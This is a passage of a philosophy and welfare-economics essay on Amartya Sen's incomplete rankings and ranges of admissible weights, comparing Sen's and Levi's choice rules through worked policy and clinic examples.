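In the remaining case, the range arises because evaluators use different weights, though each is sure of his own. In the passage that Bellanca and Biggeri quote from *Inequality Reexamined*, four evaluators value a unit of x at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of y, so the weights range from 1/5 to 1/2. Here x and y could be two components of a good life or gains to two groups. Each evaluator can score any bundle by multiplying the units of x by his own weight and adding the units of y. The table gives the scores for five bundles, some from Sen and some added here.

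| Bundle | Weight 1/2 | Weight 1/3 | Weight 1/4 | Weight 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of x and 2 of y | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| 2 of x and 1 of y | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 of x | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 of x | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 of y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four evaluators rank the first bundle above the second, but they disagree about three units of x against one unit of y. The evaluator with weight 1/2 prefers the three units of x, the one with weight 1/3 is indifferent, and the other two prefer the unit of y. When the choice is two units of x against one of y, the first evaluator is indifferent and the others prefer the unit of y. No evaluator prefers the two units of x, so the range rule ranks the unit of y above them.

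Everyone in the group would refuse to give up a unit of y for fewer than two units of x, and everyone would agree to do so for more than five. They disagree about rates between two and five. Removing the evaluators with weights of 1/3 and 1/4 would change none of this, because only the two ends of the range matter.

The shared ranking includes only comparisons that all four evaluators accept. Each evaluator holds that three units of x are at least as good as one of y, or the reverse, but neither view has the support of all four. The shared ranking therefore has a gap, although no evaluator's own ranking does, as with the two advisers who were sure of 0.8 and 1.5.

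Miyagishima and Yoshida have worked out what such a ranking looks like when people disagree about inequality. They impose four conditions on an incomplete ranking of welfare distributions:

- The ranking obeys the Pareto criterion (strong Pareto).
- Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the first the worse off, counts in a distribution's favour (the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle).
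- People whom a choice does not affect make no difference to the ranking (separability).
- The ranking does not jump when welfare levels change very slightly (continuity).

They prove that these conditions lead to a set of evaluation functions. Each function converts every person's welfare into a score and adds up the scores, and an extra unit of welfare never counts for more when it goes to someone better off. The set works like an admissible range, with functions in place of weights.

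Suppose one evaluator adds up welfare levels and another multiplies them, which gives the same order as adding their logarithms. Ann and Ben's levels of 20 and 10 have a sum of 30 and a product of 200. Levels of 15 and 14 have a sum of 29 and a product of 210, so the evaluators disagree and the two distributions are unranked. Levels of 16 and 14 have a sum of 30 and a product of 224. The first evaluator ranks them equal to the original and the second ranks them higher, so this more equal distribution ranks above the original.

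Miyagishima and Yoshida interpret the set of functions as disagreement within a society about how much to dislike inequality. But the same set could describe one undecided official, so we cannot tell from the mathematics which produced the range or whether the gap in the ranking will last.

The kind of gap a disagreement leaves depends on why people disagree. They may have seen different things. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, emphasise Sen's idea that judgments depend on a person's position, as the apparent size of the moon depends on where the observer stands. They expect such judgments to move closer together when people deliberate in public and take in more information. Gaps of this kind are tentative. A disagreement about a fact that nobody can find out leaves a permanent information gap. A gap is assertive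 only if the evaluators have heard one another out and each accepts that the others' weights are as defensible as his own, and none of Sen's four evaluators has said he accepts this.

Sen points out in the Nobel lecture that if comparisons between people are matters of opinion, combining different people's opinions looks like a social choice problem of its own. Averaging the evaluators' weights doesn't avoid this problem, because the group's verdict would depend on which good it used as the unit. Under the four weights, a unit of x is worth about 0.32 units of y on average, so ten units of x are better than three of y. But the evaluators could equally well have stated the value of y in terms of x, as 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average is then 3.5, so three units of y are worth 10.5 of x and are better than ten units of x.

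### Are the ends of a range arbitrary?

Saying that the weight lies between 1/5 and 1/2 may seem even more arbitrary than saying that it is exactly 0.3, because a range requires two exact numbers instead of one. Why is 0.5 admissible and 0.51 not? Piggins and Salles draw Sen's range as a zone of unranked options with a sharp edge on either side. Broome found this kind of edge implausible in the chain of churches.

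When the range records an actual disagreement, its ends are the weights that the most extreme evaluators hold, so they are not arbitrary in this sense. But it is then difficult to decide which evaluators to include. A fifth evaluator with a weight of 1 would double the upper end without giving any new argument, and the other four may reasonably ask for an argument before they accept the wider range.

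In the other cases, somebody has to judge where the defensible weights stop, and may get it wrong. But a misplaced end does less damage than a misplaced single number. Moving a single weight from 0.3 to 0.35 reverses the ranking of three units of x and one of y. If the upper end of the range moves from 0.5 to 0.55, some pairs become unranked, but none are reversed. For example, one unit of y ranks above 1.9 units of x before the change, and the pair is unranked afterwards. Two ranges that share more than one weight can never rank a pair in opposite orders, because the two options would have to tie at every shared weight, and options that tie at more than one weight tie at all of them.

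Many verdicts do not depend on exactly where the range ends. The verdict on Nero required knowing only that the highest admissible exchange rate for his pleasure was below 2,000. P and Q are unranked whether the advisers' range runs from 1/2 to 2 or from 0.6 to 1.7, because both ranges include weights above and below 1.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. Piggins and Salles note that Sen comes close to supervaluationism, but that does not explain why the ends of the range are blurred. Supervaluationists take it as given which ways of making a word precise are admissible, and they have no better account than Sen of where admissibility stops. It is therefore risky to assert that a pair is unrankable if the verdict depends on a weight close to an end. The advisers can fairly safely assert this of P and Q, which change places at a weight of 1. If another policy changed places with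 P at 1.95, they would do better to call that gap in the ranking tentative, because a slightly stricter view of which weights are defensible would close it.

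## When to narrow a range of weights and when to keep it

The government's advisers could rank more of their policies if they ruled out more weights. *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985) describes how someone comparing people's lives might do this. She first decides which things are valuable, such as being healthy or well nourished, which gives each a positive weight of unspecified size. She can then rank one life above another only if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. Sen advises her next to confine the weights to ranges, which may be wide, because fixing every weight exactly would be "overambitious". How far she should narrow the ranges depends on her reasons for ruling weights out.

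### Lazy ranges and false precision

An adviser who puts w between 1/100 and 100 will almost never be wrong, but will rarely be any help. Sen insists that accepting gaps in a ranking does not mean tolerating "valuational laziness". *The Idea of Justice* criticises people who end a moral disagreement by saying "you are right in your community and I am right in mine". Such laziness can lead to a worse choice. Suppose that the advisers' range runs from 1/2 to 2 only because none of them has read group B's medical records, which would show that w is 1.4. Q is then better than P by 2.4 units, but a government that believes the two are unranked may well choose P.

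A range that is too narrow can also mislead people. Suppose the advisers report only that w is 0.9 and that P is therefore best. P leads by 0.6 at that weight, but Q would lead by 0.6 if they had chosen 1.1. Ministers who see only the final figure cannot tell whether the advisers found it through research, averaged two colleagues' figures or guessed. If they saw the whole range, they would know that Q beats R at every defensible weight and that the choice between P and Q depends on something the advisers have not settled.

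A range is also easier to correct than a single figure. Suppose research determines k, the relative value of a pound to group B. Advisers who kept separate ranges for k and for p, the priority that group B deserves, can work out a new range for w. Advisers who kept only the figure 0.9 cannot update it unless they remember how they arrived at it.

Statistics can narrow the range for k but not the range for p, so better measurement alone cannot end such disputes. People have long hoped it would. Sen recalls that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, a pioneer of national income statistics, expected them to make the answers in political economy so clear that nobody would disagree.

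### What may rule out a weight

It might be sensible to narrow a range of weights only because of evidence or argument, and not merely because an answer is needed. Suppose the advisers must recommend a policy by Friday. The deadline would be just as pressing whichever weight were correct, so it gives them no reason to think that w is 0.9 rather than 1.1.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks because people often argue for a weight from their verdict on a particular case. For example, an official might work out a minimum weight from a programme she is sure she would approve. This is legitimate if she would stand by her verdict even when no decision depended on it. But if she declares that w must be above 1 because that would settle the choice between P and Q, she is reasoning backwards from her need for an answer.

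Members of group A might propose a weight of 1/2 because it favours P, which gives them more. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen quotes a speech from Shakespeare's *King John* in which Philip the Bastard promises to condemn wealth while he is a beggar and beggary once he is rich. If only self-interest supports a weight, the advisers can rule it out for lack of impartiality, but they should first check whether anyone has an impartial argument for it.

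Evidence can also lead people to narrow a range to the wrong values. Suppose the advisers ask both groups how strongly they want what the policies offer, and conclude that w is between 0.5 and 0.9, which would make P the best policy. Sen argues that people who have long gone without things often lack the courage to want them, so the strength of their desires is a distorted measure of how well off they are. If members of group B have learned to want only half as much as they otherwise would, the correct range is 1 to 1.8, and the government should prefer Q.

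Good research may widen a range. If the advisers discover that many people in group B are more seriously ill than anyone realised, they may have to allow weights up to 2.5. Advisers who accept only the evidence that narrows their range are probably responding to the need for an answer.

A government can have good reason to use a single weight before anyone has shown it to be correct. Suppose that transport officials give group B's gains a weight of 0.8 relative to group A's losses, and health officials give them a weight of 1.5. The transport officials reject a scheme in which group A loses 1 unit and group B gains 1. The health officials accept a scheme in which group A loses 1.4 units and group B gains 1. If the government had carried out the transport scheme instead, group B would have gained just as much and group A would have lost 0.4 units less. Any shared weight would prevent this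 kind of waste.

The rule can allow for this if we distinguish adopting a weight from ruling out the others. A government that tells every department to use a weight of 1 may have made a sensible administrative decision, but it has not learned that 0.8 is wrong. It would help to publish the range alongside the figure, so that people can see which decisions would change at other defensible weights.

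### Complete rankings without exact weights

How much the advisers gain by narrowing their range depends on the weights at which the ranking of two policies reverses. For any two policies, that weight is group A's loss in moving from one to the other divided by group B's gain. It is 1 for P and Q, 9/7 (about 1.29) for P and R, and 3 for Q and R.

| Admissible range | P and Q | P and R | Q and R |
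|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | Unranked | Unranked | Q is better |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Unranked | Unranked | Q is better |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | Unranked | P is better | Q is better |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | P is better | P is better | Q is better |
| 1.3 to 2 | Q is better | R is better | Q is better |

Lowering the upper end from 2 to 1.5 does not change the ranking, because no two policies change places between those weights. With a range from 0.8 to 1.25, P beats R, but P and Q stay unranked because the range still includes 1. With a range from 0.5 to 0.9, the order P, Q, R is complete, although the advisers have not settled on a single weight. Only the ratio between the groups' weights matters, so the width of a range is best measured by dividing its upper end by its lower end. By this measure, the range from 0.5 to 0.9 is wider, at 1.8, than the range from 0.8 to 1.25, at about 1.6.

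To choose between P and Q, the advisers therefore only need to know whether w is above or below 1, which may be much easier to find out than w itself.

Sen showed in 1970 that a ranking can become complete while comparisons between people are still only partial. With two groups, this is because a finite list of policies has only a finite number of weights at which two policies change places. If the correct weight isn't one of these, any range around it that contains none of them ranks every pair. For example, if the correct weight is 0.7, the range only has to stay below 1, and if it is 1.1, the range has to stay between 1 and 9/7. But if the correct weight is exactly 1, P and Q are equally good, and the advisers can establish this only by finding the exact weight.

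The room for leaving the weight inexact also shrinks as the list of policies grows. Three policies have at most three weights at which two of them change places, while ten policies may have 45 and a hundred may have 4,950. Often a government is choosing an amount rather than picking from a list. Suppose it can take t units from group A to give group B a gain of 4√t, so that each further unit taken helps B less. The best amount to take is then 4w². If w can be anything from 1/2 to 2, every amount from 1 to 16 is best at some admissible weight, so none of them is worse than any other. Narrowing the range to 0.8 to 1.25 leaves the amounts from about 2.6 to 6.3, and only an exact weight would single out one. Sen's result is therefore more helpful to a government choosing among three policies than to one setting a tax rate.

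### What learning the weight would be worth

Narrowing a range takes time and money, and we can sometimes calculate whether it is worth doing. Suppose there is a correct weight, either 1/2 or 2, and the advisers think each equally likely. Suppose also that they are uncertain only about how group B's illness affects its members, so a unit of gain to group A is worth the same in either case. We can then average each policy's scores in group A's units.

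| | Score if w is 1/2 | Score if w is 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11 | 14 | 12.5 |
| Q | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| R | 5.5 | 19 | 12.25 |
| The better choice once w is known | 11 (P) | 20 (Q) | 15.5 |

If the advisers have to recommend a policy now, they should recommend Q, which averages 14. If they can learn w first, they will recommend P when w is 1/2 and Q when w is 2, for an average of 15.5. The information is therefore worth 1.5 units of gain to group A, and a study that reveals w is worth doing if its cost is equivalent to less than that.

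The study is valuable only because it might change the recommendation. If the advisers already knew that w was either 1.4 or 2, they would choose Q in both cases and have no reason to pay to find out which.

Real studies are also fallible. Suppose a study is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever weight is correct. When it points to 1/2, P averages 11.6 and Q averages 10.4, so the advisers choose P. When it points to 2, they choose Q, which averages 17.6. Their overall average is 14.6, so the study is worth only 0.6. A study that is right no more than two-thirds of the time is worth nothing, because Q's average would be at least as high as P's even when the study pointed to 1/2.

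All these calculations assume that there is a correct weight. If there isn't, the advisers have nothing to assign odds to, and no study can show which policy they ought to have chosen. They may still benefit from learning more about the policies' effects. For example, if they discover that Q would bring group B only 5 units instead of 8, P will rank above Q at every weight from 1/2 to 2, so they can rank the policies without narrowing the original range.

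Advisers may not know whether their gap is tentative or assertive. Suppose they think there is a 40 per cent chance that a correct weight exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. If no correct weight exists, neither P nor Q would be a mistake, so a study could not prevent one. The most they should pay for a perfect study is therefore 0.6, which is 40 per cent of the 1.5 it would be worth if they were sure a correct weight existed. So they can have a reason to investigate even if they think the gap is probably assertive.

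### How averages depend on the unit

The average scores above are in group A's units. To express them in group B's units, we divide each by w, because one unit of gain to group B is worth w units of gain to group A.

| | In B's units if w is 1/2 | In B's units if w is 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Q | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| R | 11 | 9.5 | 10.25 |

P now has the highest average, although the policies and the odds have not changed. The order reverses because the exchange rate between the two units is uncertain. In group A's units, P leads Q by 3 if w is 1/2, and Q leads P by 6 if w is 2. Converting to group B's units doubles P's lead to 6 and halves Q's lead to 3. But when we convert feet to metres, we multiply every length by the same number, so the order of the averages cannot change.

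The weights themselves show the same oddity. The average of 1/2 and 2 is 1.25, so a unit of group B's gain is worth 1.25 units of group A's on average. But a unit of group A's gain is worth either 2 or 1/2 units of group B's, which also averages 1.25. Each group's unit seems to be worth a quarter more than the other's. In a well-known puzzle, one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and a similar calculation suggests that whichever envelope a person holds, she would gain 25 per cent on average by swapping.

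The advisers can avoid this problem by using a unit whose value does not depend on what they are uncertain about. If they understand group A's lives well and are uncertain only about group B's illness, they should average in group A's units and choose Q. If they are instead uncertain only about group A, they should average in group B's units and choose P. If they are uncertain about both groups, they need a third unit, perhaps the gains of other people whose circumstances they know well. But when there is no correct weight, the advisers are not uncertain about the size of anyone's gains, so they have no reason to prefer one unit to another and cannot use the averages to judge which policy is better.

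The value of the information is less sensitive to the choice of unit. In units of gain to group B, advisers who learn w before choosing average 16, compared with 14.5 for P, so the information is again worth 1.5, now in these units. With either unit, the advisers have some reason to do research, and they would disagree only about which policy to choose without it.

Replacing a range with its midpoint lets the choice of unit decide the policy, just as averaging the weights of Sen's four evaluators did. The midpoint of the advisers' range is 1.25, which favours Q. But they could equally have stated the range as the weight of group A's gains relative to group B's. That range also runs from 1/2 to 2, so its midpoint is also 1.25, but this is equivalent to setting w at 0.8, which favours P.

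The geometric mean avoids this problem. To find it, we multiply the two ends together and take the square root, which gives 1 whichever group's units we use. At a weight of 1, P and Q are equally good, but none of the advisers has argued for that, and a small change in the range would break the tie. If the upper end were 2.2 instead of 2, the geometric mean would be about 1.05 and Q would be better. The result depends entirely on the ends of the range, which the advisers find hardest to defend. Averaging is a reasonable way to use probabilities about a correct weight, if the unit is suitable. If the range reflects a disagreement or an assertive gap, a mean is at best a compromise people could agree to use.

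### Finding a weight or agreeing on one

Sen expects people to resolve some of their differences by reasoning in public about facts as well as values. Suppose members of a citizens' assembly begin with weights from 1/2 to 2 and end with 0.6 to 0.9, so that they all now prefer P. They may have discovered something about w, or they may have made a weight by agreeing on it.

The answer affects how the assembly should work. In the published Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) points out that if it is a matter of fact that some people are more miserable than others, the rules for combining opinions about this belong more to epistemology (the study of knowledge) than to ethics. An assembly trying to discover how much an illness reduces the value of money should listen most to those who know most about the illness. If it is deciding how much priority worse-off people deserve, it has less reason to count some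 opinions more than others.

Gilardone and Baujard interpret Sen's public reasoning as a "co-construction" of judgments, in which people form their views together instead of bringing fixed preferences to be added up. In their reading, wider information and sentiments both change people's judgments. They think the process also depends on a good approach to communication, which they find missing from Sen's theory, and that Sen does not clearly explain why judgments should converge. Changes that come from wider information look like discoveries. Changes that come from sentiments are harder to classify, because sympathy may help members of an assembly understand how bad an illness is, or may simply make them more generous.

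One possible test is to repeat the discussion with different people. If ten assemblies hear the same evidence separately and all end up between 0.6 and 0.9, something in the evidence or the arguments has probably ruled out the other weights, though a prejudice common to all ten could have the same effect. If some assemblies settle near 0.7 and others near 1.6, their members have more likely created a weight than discovered one. It also matters why people change their minds. A member who gives up a weight of 1.5 after hearing about group A's debts has learned something relevant, unlike one who gives it up because the meeting has gone on too long.

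Researchers can also discover a weight or a standard that other people have made. In the 1985 lectures, Sen distinguishes between assessing a person's standard of living by her own values and assessing it by the accepted standards of her society. He cites *Poor Britain*, in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used extensive questionnaires to find out which goods and activities people in Britain considered necessary. The answers were quite uniform, and about a seventh of the population lived below the minimum standard they implied. Mack and Lansley discovered what people in Britain thought, but this does not establish that those people were right. Sen notes that a deeper analysis would have to ask why they held these opinions.

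Setting a weight openly is acceptable. If the public debates the matter and Parliament adopts a weight of 1.5, officials have a democratic reason to use it. Sen likewise says that when people agree on how to rank a pair, especially after reasoning together, we can give their ranking a "specially endorsed status". But someone who has concluded that P and Q are unrankable can accept that officials should choose Q after Parliament's decision and still deny that Q is the better policy.

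### Do lasting gaps leave a theory of justice too weak?

People may discuss justice for years and still disagree about many comparisons. Stemplowska (2014), in *Sen's Modest Justice*, argues that such disagreement would leave Sen's theory with too few answers. Sen thinks a theory of justice cannot simply dismiss an impartial point of view. But impartial people include consequentialists, who judge policies by their results, and right-wing libertarians, who object to most redistribution. If we cannot rule out any of their views, Stemplowska writes, we are "condemned to persistent inconclusiveness" about countless comparisons.

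In one of Sen's own examples of the problem, three children want the same flute. One made it, one plays it best, and one has no other toys. Sen thinks there are impartial reasons for giving it to any of the three. *The Idea of Justice* offers an answer for the case where one child needs the flute for a decent life, but Stemplowska asks what we should do when the child's situation is less dramatic.

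The range rule has a similar weakness. The advisers' range from 1/2 to 2 ranks Q above R. If they have to admit one more evaluator, who sets w at 4 and so scores R at 37 and Q at 36, they lose that ranking. They would then have nothing to report, because no policy in the list would rank above any other.

Sen thinks people may well reach a reasoned agreement that policies to end widespread hunger would advance justice. Stemplowska also worries that if libertarians objected to those policies on principle, it would seem to follow from Sen's view that justice does not require them. People who disagreed in an appropriate way could then never be mistaken about justice. Stemplowska wants some theories to persuade people to accept conclusions they currently reject.

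In the 2016 lecture, Sen concedes that gaps are more likely in a theory like his than in Rawls's, which assumes that people choosing behind a veil of ignorance would all agree. But he does not see this as "a fault", because many of the world's most urgent problems require only a partial ranking. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could firmly agree that slavery should end, even though Smith would probably have given markets a larger role afterwards than Wollstonecraft would have liked.

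Stemplowska accepts that people with different ideals can support the same reform. In a physics laboratory with nine men for every woman, for example, some people might think that justice ideally requires equal numbers, while others think it requires only enough women to prevent discrimination in future appointments. Both groups have a reason to favour appointing more women now.

Sen's reply is convincing about slavery but much less so about P and Q, where reasonable people disagree about the comparison the government has to make. To answer Stemplowska there, Sen would need a stricter test for admitting a point of view. The lecture suggests one when it bases social judgments on rankings that a person "can reasonably defend" after considering other people's reasoning. An evaluator who sets w at 4 may be impartial but have no good argument for that weight, and then the advisers can leave it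 out. Sen does not say who should judge whether a defence is reasonable, and people who disagree about w will probably disagree about that too.

Stemplowska's theories that lead are compatible with keeping a range of weights. A philosopher can argue that w is 1.5 and try to persuade everyone who favours a lower weight. If she succeeds, her argument will narrow the range. Until then, officials who impose policies on people she has not persuaded have good reason to keep the wider range. Stemplowska similarly says that such theories should not serve as "blueprints for coercion".

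## How each kind of incompleteness affects choice

People often have to choose before they have finished ranking their options. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a doctor might have had to decide whether to prescribe a mix of drugs that included hydroxychloroquine, which was unproven against the virus and could cause dangerous heart rhythms. Clinical trials were under way, so the gap in the doctor's ranking was tentative. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, uses this example to argue that when a gap can close, people should keep inquiring. That is good advice for the medical profession, but the doctor had to decide before the trials ended. Sen calls this sort of advice an evasion, because the doctor is asking what to do with the information available now. Telling someone to think harder is equally evasive if the problem is too complex to work out before the decision is due.

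### Buridan's ass

Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks. People usually assume it finds them equally good, and the philosopher Isaac Levi (2009), in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*, treats them as tied for best. Sen thinks this makes the ass more foolish than it needs to be, since it would lose nothing by going to either stack. In his version, the ass cannot rank the stacks and will not eat until it has found the best one. Both stacks are maximal, but starving is not, because either stack is better. The ass should therefore go to one of the stacks, even though neither is optimal.

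Sen recommends choosing a maximal option whether the incompleteness is tentative or assertive. If one haystack is larger and the ass cannot tell which, it may pick the smaller one, but this is a trivial mistake compared with starving. If the stacks cannot be ranked, choosing either one is not a mistake. Sen accepts that the ass cannot determine by reasoning alone which stack to choose.

Jitendranath replies that the harm of starving gives the ass a reason to rank the stacks as equally good, so the story is not an example of incompleteness. But that harm is only a reason to rank each stack above nothing. Suppose one stack is hay and the other clover, and the ass still cannot rank them after a handful of hay is added to the first. By the small-improvement test, it did not judge the original stacks equal, and it should still eat. In an earlier thesis, Jitendranath also objected that Sen's rule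 could justify settling a choice by tossing a coin, which takes the choice outside rational agency. This is true of the final choice between the stacks, but the ass has already used its reason to reject starvation.

The story is an easy case for Sen because one option is much worse than the others, but his rule is harder to defend when it permits a weak compromise.

### The halfway clinic

Suppose a government can build only one clinic. A clinic in group A's town would give A a gain of 10 and group B nothing, and a clinic in B's town would do the reverse. A clinic halfway between the towns would give each group a gain of 4, because everyone would have to travel. As before, the advisers can defend any weight w from 1/2 to 2 on B's gains.

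| Clinic | Gain to A | Gain to B | Score at w = 1/2 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's town | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B's town | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Halfway | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The halfway clinic scores higher than the one in A's town when w is above 1.5, and higher than the one in B's town when w is below 2/3. Neither town clinic scores higher than it at every weight, so it is maximal and Sen's rule permits it. But w cannot be both above 1.5 and below 2/3, so at every weight at least one of the town clinics scores higher. The gap between the halfway clinic and the best clinic is smallest at w = 1, where the halfway clinic scores 2 less than both town clinics.

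If there is a correct weight, then, the halfway clinic is certainly not the best choice, and the government can know this without knowing the weight. That alone does not make it the wrong choice. Suppose a walker in thick fog knows that one path leads home and the other over a cliff, but not which is which. Waiting for daylight is certainly not the best of the three options, but it may be the right choice because the wrong path would be a disaster. Choosing the halfway clinic gives the government no such protection. Whatever odds the advisers attach to the possible weights, one of the town clinics has a higher average score, so they have a strong argument against the halfway clinic even though Sen's rule permits it.

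The argument no longer holds if no correct weight exists. No clinic is then best, so a minister who builds the halfway clinic has not passed over a better one. Sen gives the same advice for both kinds of incompleteness, but the kind seems to matter here.

### Levi's stricter rule

Levi's rule would exclude the halfway clinic in either case. It allows the chooser to pick any option that is best under at least one permissible valuation, and no others. A permissible valuation is a way of scoring the options that the chooser has not ruled out.

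*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) illustrates the rule with two leaders, George and Tony, who have to agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George thinks it best to stay the course and worst to "cut and run", and Tony thinks the opposite. Both rank a phased withdrawal second. Suppose each scores his favourite option at 1 and his least favourite at 0. If both score the phased withdrawal below 0.5, it is not best for either leader or under any weighted average of their scores, so Levi prohibits it. If both score it at 0.5 or more, it is at least as good as the other two options under some weighted average, and he permits all three.

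On this scale, the halfway clinic scores only 0.2 at either end of the advisers' range. At w = 1/2, for example, the worst clinic scores 5, the best scores 10 and the halfway clinic scores 6, a fifth of the way from worst to best. Changing how much the halfway clinic benefits each group shows where Sen and Levi disagree.

| Gain to each group from the halfway clinic | Sen's rule | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|
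| 3 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 4 | Permitted | Ruled out |
| 6 | Permitted | Permitted |

With a gain of 3 each, the halfway clinic never scores more than 9, so the clinic in A's town always scores higher. With a gain of 6 each, the halfway clinic scores 12 at w = 1, more than the town clinics' 10.

Levi's rule permits the halfway clinic when the only alternative is the clinic in either A's town or B's town, but rules it out when both alternatives are available. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) explains that this can happen because the rule selects every option that comes first under at least one valuation, rather than ranking options in pairs. Levi accepts this consequence, and it is less strange than it sounds. A minister choosing between the halfway clinic and A's town can defend the halfway clinic by pointing out that w might be 1.8. If B's town is also available,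 a weight of 1.8 supports building there instead.

Levi explicitly rejects Sen's rule. He thinks permissible valuations are neither true nor false, but that a rational person must still choose an option that is best under one of them. He thinks allowing any other choice would relax the standards of rational choice too far. This argument won't persuade someone who already accepts Sen's rule. Levi's position is more persuasive as a demand for justification, because a minister who builds the halfway clinic cannot name a single defensible weight under which it is the best option.

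Sen's 1997 paper "Maximization and the Act of Choice" proves that every maximal option is best in some complete ordering compatible with the incomplete ranking. Levi's test is stricter, because he requires one weight to fill all the gaps in the ranking, while the theorem lets us fill each gap however we like. The advisers have not ranked any pair of clinics, so every ordering of the three is compatible, including one that puts the halfway clinic first. But the halfway clinic fails Levi's test because no weight produces that ordering. The weight w would again have to be above 1.5 and below 2/3.

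Someone who objects to leaving either group with nothing might multiply the two gains instead of taking a weighted sum. The halfway clinic would then come first, with a score of 16 against 0 for the others. If the advisers think this is a defensible way to value the clinics, they were wrong to consider only weighted sums, and Levi's rule would permit the halfway clinic too. Before they use his rule to exclude a compromise, they should check that they haven't left out a valuation that favours it.

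### Tossing a coin between the towns

The government could also toss a coin to decide which town gets the clinic. Each group would then gain 5 on average, compared with 4 from the halfway clinic. The coin toss has an average score of 5 + 5w, which is higher than the halfway clinic's 4 + 4w at every weight. So if the coin toss is available and should be valued by its average score, the halfway clinic is no longer maximal and Sen's rule excludes it as well. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) shows more generally that the two rules agree once people can randomise among their options.

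An average score is less clearly the right measure when the gaps are assertive. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer with no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. The consumer does not prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to making no trade, nor gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin toss between these trades sounds attractive because it brings one extra apple and one extra orange on average, but the consumer will end up with one of the two trades, and prefers neither to making no trade. Lederman therefore proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

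If there is a correct weight, Negative Dominance does not rule out the coin toss being better than the halfway clinic, because at least one of the town clinics is better whatever the weight is, even if the advisers do not know which. If the gaps are assertive, neither town clinic is better than the halfway clinic. The coin toss can lead only to one of them, so by Negative Dominance it is not better either.

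A minister who defends the halfway clinic in this way has to accept Negative Dominance elsewhere too, and it has a surprising cost. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, consider two people who could each become an artist or a banker. The two lives are unrankable, and remain so if the artist earns slightly more. Compare these lotteries:

- One person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and a coin decides who does which.
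- A coin decides whether both become artists, with the slightly higher pay, or both become bankers.

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of being an artist or a banker, but artists earn more in the second, so it offers everyone better prospects. Yet neither outcome of the second lottery is better than either outcome of the first, because two artists or two bankers cannot be ranked against one of each. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the second lottery is not better, although nobody has any reason to prefer the first.

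Tarsney and colleagues use this conflict to argue that there are no unrankable options. They add that people who still believe in such options would do best to give up Negative Dominance, especially if they think of a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Broome's view that "better" is vague fits that description. On this view, the coin toss can be better than the halfway clinic even though it is indeterminate which of its outcomes is better. Someone who believes the gaps are assertive in Sen's sense can keep Negative Dominance only by denying that a lottery with better prospects for everyone is better.

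The clinics example is a weaker argument against Negative Dominance than the careers example. The coin toss leaves one group with nothing, and cautious people might reasonably prefer a certain gain of 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0. The lotteries over careers avoid this objection because the second lottery is better for each person, however cautious.

### Waiting for a better ranking

The government might wait rather than choose at once. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the benefits of any clinic by a tenth. Suppose also that the correct weight is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2, as in the earlier calculation, and that the year's research will reveal which it is. If the government waits, it will either build in A's town and score 9 or build in B's town and score 18, for an average of 13.5. Waiting is therefore worthwhile, because the most the government can average by building now is 12.5,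 in B's town.

If the gap is assertive, waiting a year will not produce a new ranking. The government will face the same choice, but each clinic will be worth a tenth less. Whichever clinic it then builds, building that one immediately would have been better at every weight. The government may still have other reasons to wait, such as the chance that a site that suits both towns will come up for sale.

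Waiting is also pointless if the information gap is permanent, but the halfway clinic is then still certainly not best. Whether the government should wait therefore depends on whether anyone is likely to find the weight in time, while the objection to the halfway clinic depends only on whether a weight exists.

Waiting is itself an option that the chooser must compare with the others. The doctor who waits for the trial results has in effect decided not to prescribe the drugs tonight. Sometimes a chooser can reduce the harm of waiting while keeping the options open, as when a government buys land in both towns and runs a temporary clinic until the research is done. This makes sense if the research has a fair chance of settling how the towns compare, but otherwise the government is paying for land it will never use.

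### Swaps that end in a loss

Suppose the government decides to build the clinic in A's town, but a new minister moves the project to B's town. The two clinics are unranked, so Sen's rule permits the change. A later minister moves it back, but the redesigns have used up part of the budget, so the clinic in A's town will now bring a gain of only 9. Sen's rule permits this change too, because 9 is more than 10w if w is below 0.9. The government ends up with a clinic that is worse at every weight than the one it first planned. Levi's rule would not have prevented this, because each minister chose a clinic that was the better of the two under some admissible weight.

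Philosophers have mostly discussed losses like this in connection with circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a person who prefers y to x, z to y and x to z. Such a person would pay a little for each swap and finish with the original option and less money. But this person has a positive reason to make every swap, whereas the ministers are only permitted to make theirs, so they can decline without going against their ranking. *Optimization and Beyond* reports two standard replies to the argument about circular preferences, which are to look ahead and to stick to a plan. Both would help the ministers. If they could see the whole series of changes coming, they would compare its result with the original plan and refuse to start, but governments rarely see that far ahead.

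A government could remember the options it has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them. It would then reject the smaller clinic in A's town. The later minister might object that the original clinic is no longer available, and that a government which had never planned it would be free to choose the smaller one. That is true, but past actions often limit what people may do now, as promises do. Since the ranking permits both remaining clinics, the government does not violate it by choosing between them on the basis of its past decisions.

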